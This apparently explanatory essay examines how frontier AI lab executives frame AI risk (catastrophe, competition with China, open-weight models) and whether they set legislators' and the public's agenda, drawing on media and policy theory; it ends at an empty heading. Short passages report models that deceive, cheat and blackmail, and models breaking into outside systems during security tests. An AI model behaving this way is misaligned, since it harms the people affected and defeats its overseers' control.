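# How frontier lab executives shape which AI risks the public and legislators attend to

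## Agenda-setting, framing and what would count as executive influence

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Their executives are among the best-known voices on the dangers of AI. Since 2023 they have testified to the US Congress, signed public statements and published long essays, much of it about harm their own products might do. Legislators listen partly because few people outside the labs have worked with the newest systems. The executives have a large financial stake in the rules those legislators write.

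Frontier lab executives frame AI in three recurring ways. The catastrophe frame presents AI as a possible cause of human extinction or mass death, and the competition frame treats it as a contest that the United States must win against China. The open-source frame concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Some executives describe these models as a public good that rules would damage, while others describe them as a danger that rules must cover.

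In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could do significant harm to the world. If the senators had then spent a year on AI systems that might escape human control, and hardly discussed software that wrongly refuses people loans or benefits, Altman might have led them to that subject. Or they might have been worried already, from reading the same news as everyone else, and invited him for that reason. Telling these cases apart takes some theory, most of it older than AI policy.

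### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people or legislators treat as important, rather than what they conclude about them. The classic study was published by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw in 1972. During the 1968 presidential election, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and measured how much emphasis each issue received in the newspapers, magazines and television news that reached those voters. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of +.967, where +1 would be a perfect match.

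Later figures are lower but still substantial. Looking back on the research, McCombs put most correlations between media and public rankings at +.50 or better. Across the 1960s, coverage in news magazines correlated at +.78 with Americans' answers when Gallup asked them to name the country's most important problem.

A correlation of this kind doesn't show what causes what. Editors may print what they think readers already worry about, and a bad month in a war will affect both editors and readers. Research that follows opinion over time gives better evidence. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes Swedish work by Shehata and Strömbäck in which issues with more coverage in the traditional news came to seem more important to the public, though issues low on the media's agenda showed no such effect. The paper also reports a doubt that Bennett and Iyengar raised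 about the United States in 2008. They argued that people now choose channels that suit their existing interests, which may leave the traditional media with little power to set a common agenda.

Setting a legislature's agenda is also different from persuading its members. An executive who got Congress to spend a year on one danger would have set its agenda, even if the executive then lost every vote on the issue.

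### Framing

Two people can put the same issue on the agenda but frame it differently. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gave the account that most later work uses. It defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame promotes a particular definition of a problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though a given text need not include all four. In Entman's example, the cold war frame in American foreign news, the problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the moral charge was atheistic aggression and the remedy was US support for the other side.

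The same scheme fits AI. In the catastrophe frame, the problem is loss of control or mass death, the cause is building more capable models without adequate safeguards, the moral charge is recklessness, and the remedy might be compulsory testing or a licence to train the largest models. In the competition frame, the problem is falling behind China, and a licensing rule, which is a remedy in the catastrophe frame, looks like part of the cause.

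Entman retells an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky on how wording affects choices. People chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they were told that the certain option would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they were told that 400 people would die under the same option, 22 percent did. The experiment is an imperfect guide to AI, because talk of extinction and talk of China are not two descriptions of identical facts. Entman's example from surveys on AIDS is a closer parallel. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Both considerations were real, and the question determined which of them people had in mind.

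Entman warns that the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone, because salience depends on both the text and the reader's existing beliefs. A reader may overlook a heavily emphasised idea and remember an obscure one that fits those beliefs. This warning applies to any count of words in newspapers or hearings.

The competing frames for AI have also changed. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied American discussion of AI from 2017 to 2019 and distinguished an innovation frame (growth and productivity), an ethics frame (bias, rights, accountability, safety) and a competition frame centred on China. None of the three was devoted to catastrophe. Schiff noted that an "AI safety" frame had grown popular only in more recent years, roughly when lab executives became prominent witnesses. That timing raises the question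 of whether executives influenced the change, but it is also consistent with several other explanations.

### How an issue reaches the point of decision

Attention to a problem is not enough to produce a law. The political scientist John W. Kingdon gave the most widely used account of what else has to happen in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream contains the issues competing for policymakers' attention, the policy stream contains ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government have developed, and the political stream contains such things as the national mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, often briefly, in which someone can join the three. Kingdon called the people who invest time, energy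 and money in doing so policy entrepreneurs.

A chief executive who warns Congress of a danger and proposes a licensing agency is acting much like a policy entrepreneur. Kingdon wrote that ideas can come from anywhere, and that an item's prominence depends less on who raises it than on the climate in government and its receptivity to ideas of that type. If this is right, the same warning from the same executive could sway one Congress but not the next.

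DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the theory, and they acknowledge a long-standing complaint that scholars use its vocabulary without agreeing on definitions. With terms this loose, a historian can describe almost any law after the fact as the result of some entrepreneur exploiting a window. Such an account of an AI law is a useful description, but to count as evidence of influence, it would need some sign that the law would have looked different without the entrepreneur.

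### Keeping an issue off the agenda

Influence can also mean keeping an issue from being discussed. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued that political scientists who looked only at decisions were missing half of power. They used the term nondecision-making for confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths and political procedures. Somebody may gain a great deal when an issue never reaches a vote, even though there is no result to show who won and who lost.

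Entman's example of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War shows how this can work through the news. American elites tacitly agreed not to argue for options such as negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. News coverage therefore presented the whole debate as a choice between war now and sanctions now with war probably later. Critics who favored other options got little publicity, so they won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider those options. Something similar may have happened with AI in Canada. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Dandurand and others, who argue that mainstream Canadian media were reluctant to cover controversies in AI development, in a country that treated its AI industry as a national imperative.

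The main effect of a frontier lab's warning about extinction might be to draw attention away from other issues. The company could benefit from a long debate about future catastrophe if that debate leaves no time for discrimination, copyright or working conditions, even if the warning was sincere and its chief executive did not intend this.

This kind of influence is hard to prove. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept had never become a useful analytic tool and that it confused covert control with a more general bias in the system. The objection applies here. A Senate committee might ignore faulty benefits software because companies worked to keep it off the schedule, or because Congress has seldom paid much attention to people who claim benefits. Only the first would be executive influence. An issue's absence from the agenda is informative when researchers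 can compare it with something, such as a bill that a member introduced and a committee dropped, a draft that lost a clause after a meeting, or another country's parliament that took up the issue when faced with the same technology.

Bachrach and Baratz also distinguished power from influence, terms that writers on lobbying tend to use interchangeably. In their sense, one party has power over another when the two disagree and the other gives way for fear of losing something it values more. Without a threatened penalty, there may be influence but not power. An executive who changes a senator's mind with a technical explanation has influence, whereas a company that credibly threatens to withhold a product or fund the senator's opponent has power.

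### The chain from statement to rule

The claim that executives shape AI law through public debate depends on a chain of four causal links. Each link needs its own evidence, and in each case something other than executive influence could produce a similar pattern.

| Link | Evidence that would show influence | A pattern that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Executive statement to news coverage | Reporters take over an executive's definition of the problem, or proposed remedy, even in articles that do not quote the executive | Executives comment on a subject that already fills the news |
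| News coverage to public concern | People who saw the coverage come to rate that risk higher than similar people who did not | A new product worries people who have used it |
| Public concern to legislators' attention | Legislators take up a risk after the public does, and in the public's terms | The public picks up a concern from its politicians |
| Legislators' attention to rules | A provision matches an executive's earlier proposal, and drafts or votes show that it displaced an alternative | The provision was in circulation before the executive spoke |

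Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", because it shows which actors competed to dominate the story. Executives may not be among them. Bruinsma and colleagues found 74 opinion articles that were really about AI in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10, while 4 came from authors in both business and academia. Opinion pages are a small part of the news and Sweden has no frontier lab of the American kind, but the figures show that a national debate about AI can take place without being led by company executives.

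The link between news coverage and legislators is the most disputed part. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, found that studies disagree about whether the media influence politicians much. The doubters they cite include Walker, who found that the *New York Times* followed rather than led the Senate on three safety laws, and Kingdon, whose Washington interviewees gave only rare examples of the media being important. Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, Political Agendas and Public Policy*, gave the media a larger role, arguing that coverage can force politicians to take a position and so speed up or slow down a policy already under way. These views are compatible if coverage has more effect on how fast an issue moves than on whether it reaches the political agenda.

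Effects also shrink at each link. If each of the four links passed on half of the change it received, a shift in what executives said would be one-sixteenth of its original size by the time it reached legislation. These figures are only illustrative, but they give reason to be sceptical of any argument that attributes a law to a famous speech without examining the steps between them.

Executives can also influence legislators without first persuading the public, through testimony, private meetings and the lobbyists their companies employ. Even if voters never worried much about extinction, executives could still have persuaded Congress directly. The evidence to look for is uptake, meaning a legislator's repetition or adoption of a claim, phrase or proposal that an executive put forward earlier. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) concludes that experts, more than the public, drove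 the early American agenda on AI, which gives some reason to take direct influence seriously.

### Rival explanations

Even a perfect sequence, in which an executive speaks, newspapers report, the public worries and Congress acts, could come about without executive influence.

Events may prompt executives, reporters and legislators to turn to AI at the same time. A release like that of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives a chief executive a reason to speak, a reporter a reason to write and a senator a reason to call a hearing. Bruinsma and colleagues cite work by Xian and others in which peaks in news about generative AI coincided with major breakthroughs and policy debates. But events explain the amount of attention better than its direction. In Sweden, which ChatGPT also reached, Bruinsma and colleagues saw opinion articles put more emphasis from 2022 onwards on short-term risks, such as concrete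 problems already present. The number of articles was small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a new model does not by itself turn attention to catastrophe, and that the influence of particular speakers is more likely to show in which risks get attention.

Another possibility is that executives repeat ideas that researchers and campaigners raised first. In March 2023, two months before Altman's testimony, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of large language models. The physicist Max Tegmark initiated it, and both AI researchers and industry chief executives signed. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky went further, arguing for shutting AI development down. Timnit Gebru and colleagues at the DAIR Institute, a research group, replied to the letter by asking for attention to concrete harms in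 the present. The dispute over which risks deserve attention therefore predates the best-known executive testimony. Executives can still amplify an idea they didn't invent, as when it circulates among researchers for years but reaches Congress only after a chief executive repeats it. Dating the first use of a phrase can establish who originated it, but measuring amplification requires knowing how far the idea had spread before and after executives took it up.

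The explanation hardest to rule out is selection, in which politicians pick the executives who already agree with them. Committee chairs choose their witnesses, and presidents choose whom to invite to dinner. Executives can produce the same agreement by asking only for what they expect to get. Bachrach and Baratz discuss this as the "rule of anticipated reactions". If a president sends Congress only bills that most members will like, the bills will all pass, but this doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. Likewise, a lab whose proposals regularly become policy may be good at predicting what policymakers will accept.

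The competition frame is especially open to this doubt, because the heads of today's labs can hardly have introduced it to Washington. Schiff found it in 187 of the 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter from 2017 to 2019, about one in eight, and described a remarkable bipartisan consensus behind it in official bodies such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. An executive who warned of China in 2024 was repeating to many legislators what they had said themselves five years earlier. The idea does have some roots in industry, since Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission.

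Evidence against selection has to show that someone's position or attention changed. A legislator's record before meeting an executive helps, as does a case in which legislators first resisted a proposal and later adopted it. The best evidence is an experiment that randomly assigns messages to legislators, because then their own preferences cannot determine who hears what. Time-series methods, which test whether one group's attention regularly rises before another's, provide evidence of intermediate strength. Schiff, who used them, cautioned that they give only limited support for causal claims, since two groups' attention may rise in sequence because both are responding to something else.

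### Influence and regulatory capture

Critics often describe the labs' role in policy as regulatory capture, a stricter term than industry influence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. A good law that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad law they had no part in. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, since AI regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold.

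The mechanisms can be direct, such as lobbying, donations or hiring former officials, or they can run through intermediaries such as universities, think tanks and the press. Wei and colleagues classify agenda-setting as a form of information capture, their term for shaping what policymakers know. Because agenda-setting is a channel, showing that executives set the agenda would establish part of the second condition but not the first.

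People who accuse the labs of capture often mean the version that the economist George Stigler described in 1971, in which established firms want strict regulation, especially licences, because it keeps out new competitors. This is the usual charge against executives who warn of catastrophe and ask for rules. The broader definition also covers firms that get rules weakened, left unenforced or never written, so it applies equally to executives who cite China or open-source innovation as a reason not to regulate. Wei and colleagues add that companies sometimes make the accusation themselves when it suits their interests, for instance to oppose a rule they would rather avoid.

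The public-interest condition is the hardest to apply, because people disagree about what AI policy is for. A licensing law will look like protection to someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility, and like a barrier to entry to someone who thinks it fanciful. Most of the policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

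## What executives have said about AI risk since 2023

Executives have set out their views on AI in essays, open letters and interviews. The essays and letters are better evidence of how executives frame AI, because in interviews and testimony someone else chooses the questions. When these texts are sorted by Entman's four functions of framing (problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy), the catastrophe, competition and open-source frames overlap a good deal, and executives who share a frame often disagree about the remedy.

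### The catastrophe frame

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported more than 300 signatories. They included the heads of three leading labs (Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The signatories listed with the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* do not include Elon Musk, who founded xAI that year, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft or Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips.

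The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement names AI as the cause of an extinction risk but doesn't mention the companies that build it or blame anyone. It calls for making the risk a global priority without proposing a law or institution, although the comparison with nuclear war hints at treaties and inspections. The Center kept the statement short deliberately, explaining that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it wanted to make known how many experts shared that concern. The brevity also allowed people who wanted a licensing agency and people who wanted only more research to sign the same text. A signature is therefore good evidence that an executive was willing to put extinction on the public agenda, but poor evidence of what the executive wanted done about it.

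In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears in about 2027 and can take ten actions in the time anyone else takes one. He writes that a national security adviser would worry that the country might be hostile, that terrorists might use its people to cause destruction, or that a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even if the country were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment, and the speed of change could destabilise society in ways nobody foresaw.

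Amodei traces the danger of a hostile AI to how companies train their models. He writes that training is closer to growing something than to building it, and that it has already produced models that deceive, cheat and blackmail. But he rejects the best-known argument for expecting AI to destroy humanity, which holds that a model trained on many different tasks learns that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and so comes to seek power in the real world. He objects that this assumes a model with one coherent goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. He fears instead that some of the strange behaviour models already show will be both persistent and destructive, and that developers cannot reliably control it. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on.

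He criticises people who talked about AI in quasi-religious terms in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks they made a backlash inevitable. He also criticises American policymakers who deny that AI carries any risk. In January 2026 he proposed voluntary steps by companies, and limited rules while researchers find out whether stronger ones are necessary.

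Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) called for much more regulation, modeled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He wrote that the evidence had changed, above all because the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by his own company, Anthropic, showed that AI could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure.

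### The competition frame

Schiff's count of congressional messages shows that legislators were talking about a race with China years before ChatGPT. Altman gave his version in *Who will control the future of AI?*, a July 2024 opinion essay for the *Washington Post*. He presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments, and wrote that "there is no third option".

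Altman's essay performs all four of Entman's framing functions. The problem he defines is that authoritarian governments, if they led in AI, would spy on their citizens, build new cyberweapons and force foreign companies to hand over user data. He attributes this threat to heavy spending by governments that want to overtake the United States, including China, which aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. He makes a moral judgement by contrasting democratic values with authoritarian ones. As a remedy, he lists four tasks: better security against the theft of models, far more data centres and power plants, a clear policy on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms.

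The essay does not mention extinction, though Altman had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk fourteen months earlier. It discusses safety under the heading of international norms, where Altman also recommended a continuing dialogue with China, so it is less hostile to cooperation than its opening suggests. Its practical emphasis is on building data centres and power plants, which OpenAI also needs in order to grow. Altman wanted governments to move faster, and in an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he complained that he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants".

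In March 2025, OpenAI advised the White House on a national AI plan and asked for relief from state AI laws so that American companies could stay ahead of China. The 2024 essay had cited the race as a reason for the government to build things and make alliances, and OpenAI was now also citing it as a reason to remove rules.

Amodei also uses the competition frame, and gives it more weight than his reputation would suggest. In a statement on open-weight models that Anthropic published in July 2026, he said his main concern was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He ranked cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with bad goals of their own second. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* made a similar observation about his June essay. But his remedy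 differs from Altman's. He wants to stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, arguing that Chinese labs cannot build better models than American ones without American chips. He also wants to deter large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one.

Hassabis sees the race itself as a source of danger. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay, he described the field as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's understanding of them. His remedy could extend to a coordinated slowdown among the labs. Altman's essay describes the same rivalry but treats losing it as the problem.

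Executives can also cite competition with China as a reason to hurry whether the United States is ahead or behind. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, told Bloomberg one May that the United States was two or three years ahead of China. By November he was reportedly warning that it had fallen behind, according to Lovely, a journalist who has collected executives' statements on existential risk.

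### The open-source frame

In a public letter in July 2024, when Meta released its Llama 3.1 models, Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives and would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He was still making a version of that argument two years later, when, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments.

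By then the argument had many more backers. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, matched the leading systems, and American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using such models. Fortune (2026) reported that on July 24 Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter against over-restriction, which then had 25 corporate signatories. A later Fortune (2026) article reported that OpenAI was on an expanded list that Microsoft posted. By August 3 more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

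Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) describes the problem as the concentration of advanced AI in a few closed providers, each of which is a single point of failure, and argues that premature restrictions on open models would make this worse. It appeals to the values of fairness and independence, saying that the gains from AI should spread widely and that customers should control the systems they rely on. The signatories ask the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and leave open models legal. They concede that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect.

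Amodei replied on July 27 in the statement for Anthropic. He warned that developers of open-weight models have little ability to apply safeguards or monitor use, and can never withdraw a model that proves dangerous. He did not ask for a ban, and wrote that Anthropic never had. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would target the wrong people, because anyone planning an attack is unlikely to be a legitimate American business.

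The two sides agree on more than their public quarrel suggested. Both oppose prohibition, and both want targeted action against companies that unlawfully copy closed models. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter relies on the history of open-source software, where many people look for flaws and a fix can spread quickly. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years, as it did with Covid-19 vaccines. Neither text contains measurements that would settle the matter. Amodei proposes testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release and letting the results decide.

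### Disagreement among the executives

Some of the best-known executives have never accepted the view of AI as a potential catastrophe. Within weeks of the extinction statement, Nadella told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the full range of human abilities), and that he looked forward to abundance for eight billion people. Huang told the *New Yorker* in November 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, and compared how it works to a microwave oven. Zuckerberg said in April 2024 that he did not think anything the field would build in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. Lovely's collection, the source of these quotations, also shows that the sceptics' views are more mixed than these remarks suggest. Nadella had agreed in February 2023 that runaway AI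 would be "a real problem", and wanted companies to begin with uses in which people are unquestionably in charge. Huang told an audience that no AI should learn without a human in the loop.

Musk's position on AI risk is hard to classify. He warned Zuckerberg about AI over dinner years before ChatGPT, and in March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. He then founded a frontier lab.

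The table gives one or two characteristic positions for each executive. It includes Nvidia's Huang and Microsoft's Nadella because they take part in the same debate, though Nvidia supplies the labs and Microsoft was for years best known in AI as OpenAI's partner.

| Executive | Framing | Date | Remedy proposed or endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Competition | July 2024 | A US-led coalition, more data centres and power plants, export rules, international norms |
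| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Catastrophe and competition | June and July 2026 | Compulsory testing, government power to block a release, chip controls |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Catastrophe, with the race as a cause | July 2026 | A standards body that industry funds and the government oversees |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Catastrophe | March 2023 | A six-month pause |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Open models as a public good | July 2024 and July 2026 | Wide access to powerful AI |
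| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Economic benefit | February and June 2023 | Early uses that keep humans in charge |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Open models as a public good, and competition | July 2026 | No ban on open-weight models |

Several of these positions moved closer together in the summer of 2026. Hassabis proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Labs would at first voluntarily submit their most capable models for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before entering the US market. Nadella endorsed the idea, and Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, according to Fortune (2026).

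Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Altman, Amodei and Hassabis as agreeing in writing for the first time on outside testing of frontier models before release. They still differed over who should have the final word, which left legislators without a single industry position on enforcement. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start, while Hassabis wanted a body that began with voluntary reviews. Altman preferred a US-led international forum, loosely based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and could deny them access to frontier models if they failed to comply.

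### How Altman and Amodei changed their emphasis

Altman's language about catastrophe was once the starkest of any lab leader's. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he was asked for his worst case in January 2023, he answered, "Lights out for all of us." That May, senators asked him a similar question under oath and he did not mention extinction, though he signed the extinction statement the same month. By November 2023 he was telling interviewers that he did not expect humanity to go extinct, and he had told a San Francisco audience that current models were fine and did not need heavy regulation. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, the only risk he named was disruption to jobs. That December he predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less".

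Lovely, who assembled most of this record, reads it as a retreat that coincided with OpenAI's approach to profitability. The record also supports a milder reading. According to a May 2023 blog post, which its publisher removed at OpenAI's request, Altman was already saying in private that existing models were not dangerous and that only future ones needed regulation. His view of existing models may have changed less than what he chose to stress in public. The idea of an atomic energy agency for AI also recurs in his early statements, the 2024 essay and his 2026 proposal.

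AI's dangers became prominent again in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that advanced models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition asking the U.S. government to develop international tools for slowing AI development if it started to escape human control. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition, and he discussed such tools with the White House, Axios reported. He wanted governments, rather than any single company, to decide when to use them.

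Amodei's public statements took a similar course. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. A year later he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 14,000 words on how good a future with AI could be. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* reproduces a passage in which he argued that fear alone does not motivate people enough and that they also need hope. When an interviewer asked in November 2024 for his latest estimate of the odds of doom, he declined to give one and said that the "last thing we wanna do is slow down". Across his two essays of 2026, he moved from supporting limited rules to supporting an AI regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration.

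Amodei explained the earlier restraint in his June essay. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and most policymakers would accept only a hands-off approach. Anthropic therefore asked for measures that "felt like all that was possible", such as export controls and transparency laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. It later supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei's account comes close to admitting that Anthropic limited its requests to what it expected policymakers to accept, which Bachrach and Baratz discussed as the rule of anticipated reactions. The passage of those laws is therefore weak evidence of the company's power to change legislators' minds. The 2026 proposals are a better test because they go well beyond what Congress had shown willingness to enact.

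### A discourse analysis of fourteen texts

Quotations like these can be cherry-picked to make anyone who has given hundreds of interviews look alarmed or complacent. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to avoid this by setting rules in advance for selecting texts. The study began with 19 people who had power over how companies fund, develop and deploy AI: the chief executives and technology chiefs of leading AI companies and of Nvidia, the managing partners of venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Zuckerberg and Musk. A search in March 2025 for their book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts since 2017, each of at least 750 words, produced 32 texts. Pérez-Urbina then ranked the writers by how much and how often they had written, and kept two texts by each of the top seven: Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa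 Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

Pérez-Urbina looked for the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complicated social problems. The study labelled sentences that expressed or contradicted this belief, and sentences that responded to worries about AI. It counted the labels per 1,000 words and gave the more forceful kinds double weight. A text's score is its total for the doctrine minus its total against it. For example, if a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress, a belief with double weight, that is three per 1,000 words, which adds six points to the total for the doctrine.

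The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Andreessen's two were extreme and one-sided in favour of it, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were the clearest outlier against it. Ten of the 14 texts combined the promise of a near-utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable engine of progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks, but in each the author then managed, justified or resolved the concern in a way that favoured technology. The fourteenth, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged none. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Altman's score rose sharply between his *Washington Post* essay and *The Intelligence Age*, published only two months later.

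That last result supports the account of Altman's softening in 2024, but two texts are weak evidence of a trend. Pérez-Urbina cautions that differences between an author's texts may reflect audience and occasion more than a change of conviction. The scores also do not measure the catastrophe frame. An author who warned of extinction and proposed technical safety research would gain points against the doctrine for the warning and in favour of it for the solution.

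One of the study's inferences looks too strong. Pérez-Urbina notes that 18 of the 19 people did not sign the March 2023 call for a pause, and takes this as a sign that they diverged from the safety-first discourse of the time. Yet at least five of the 19 (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Scott and Suleyman) signed the extinction statement two months later. They evidently shared the worry but rejected a pause as the remedy. Counting signatures misses this distinction, which Entman's scheme captures.

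Hassabis and Musk are missing from the 14 texts because neither had published anything eligible. Pérez-Urbina excluded social media posts, and counted interviews and speeches only if someone had published them as articles. This method favours people who write essays over people who reach the public in other ways, most clearly Musk, who owns the platform X. Without Hassabis, the sample lacks a signatory of the extinction statement whose later essay blames the race itself. Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang are also missing, so the sample includes only two of the seven executives in the table above. Investors wrote six of the 14 texts. The results therefore represent prolific writers on technology better than the heads of frontier labs. They also exclude the essays of 2026, which appeared after the search ended.

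Pérez-Urbina makes no claim about how these texts affected the public or policymakers. The texts could not support one, because an essay shows only what its author wanted readers to worry about. In January 2026, after three years of warnings from the heads of the leading labs, Amodei wrote that "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions".

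## News coverage: who is quoted and which risks appear

Most people encounter lab executives' arguments in the news rather than in the executives' own essays. Journalists decide whom to quote and which risks to describe. Researchers study these choices with content analysis, in which people or software sort texts into categories under fixed rules and count the results. These studies have found that people from the technology industry are among the most prominent voices in news about AI. Yet extinction, which several lab executives have publicly warned about, takes up only a small part of the coverage of AI's harms.

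### How a content analysis works

In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied how the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered AI from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. They kept only articles that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph, which left 208. A rule like this can change a sample a great deal. Bruinsma and colleagues found 318 articles that mentioned AI in Swedish opinion pages, but only 74 were really about it.

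The researchers then write a codebook, which sets out what counts as an example of each category. The codebook for the three American newspapers had 40 variables, including the benefits and costs that an article mentioned and the people it cited. Coders had to record a benefit even if the article presented it only as a possibility, unless the article described it as unlikely. Three graduate students practised with one of the researchers, and the researchers then tested how well the students agreed on a subset of the articles.

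Percent agreement can overstate how consistently coders apply a rare category. Suppose two coders each mark 5 percent of articles as mentioning extinction, but choose them at random. They will agree on about 90 percent of the articles, nearly always because both left an article unmarked. Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure, corrects for this. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so random coders score about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. In this example, chance would produce disagreement on 9.5 percent of articles, so coders who disagreed on 2 percent would have an alpha of 1 − 2/9.5, or about 0.79. Vicsek and colleagues' student coders generally scored above 0.80.

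Larger studies leave most of the coding to software, often a language model. Researchers code a few hundred items by hand and compare the software's answers with their own. They measure precision (the share of items the software put in a category that belong there) and recall (the share of items belonging in the category that the software found). The F1 score combines the two, and 1 is perfect. A high score means that the software reproduces the researchers' judgement, but the results can still mislead if the categories are badly chosen.

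To show that executives promote a particular risk through the news, a study has to record who raises which risk, and few studies do. It isn't enough to count how many articles mention job losses or extinction and, separately, how many of the people quoted are executives, academics or officials. A reporter may quote Altman about data centres in an article that mentions no danger, and an article about extinction may quote only academics.

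### Who speaks in news about AI

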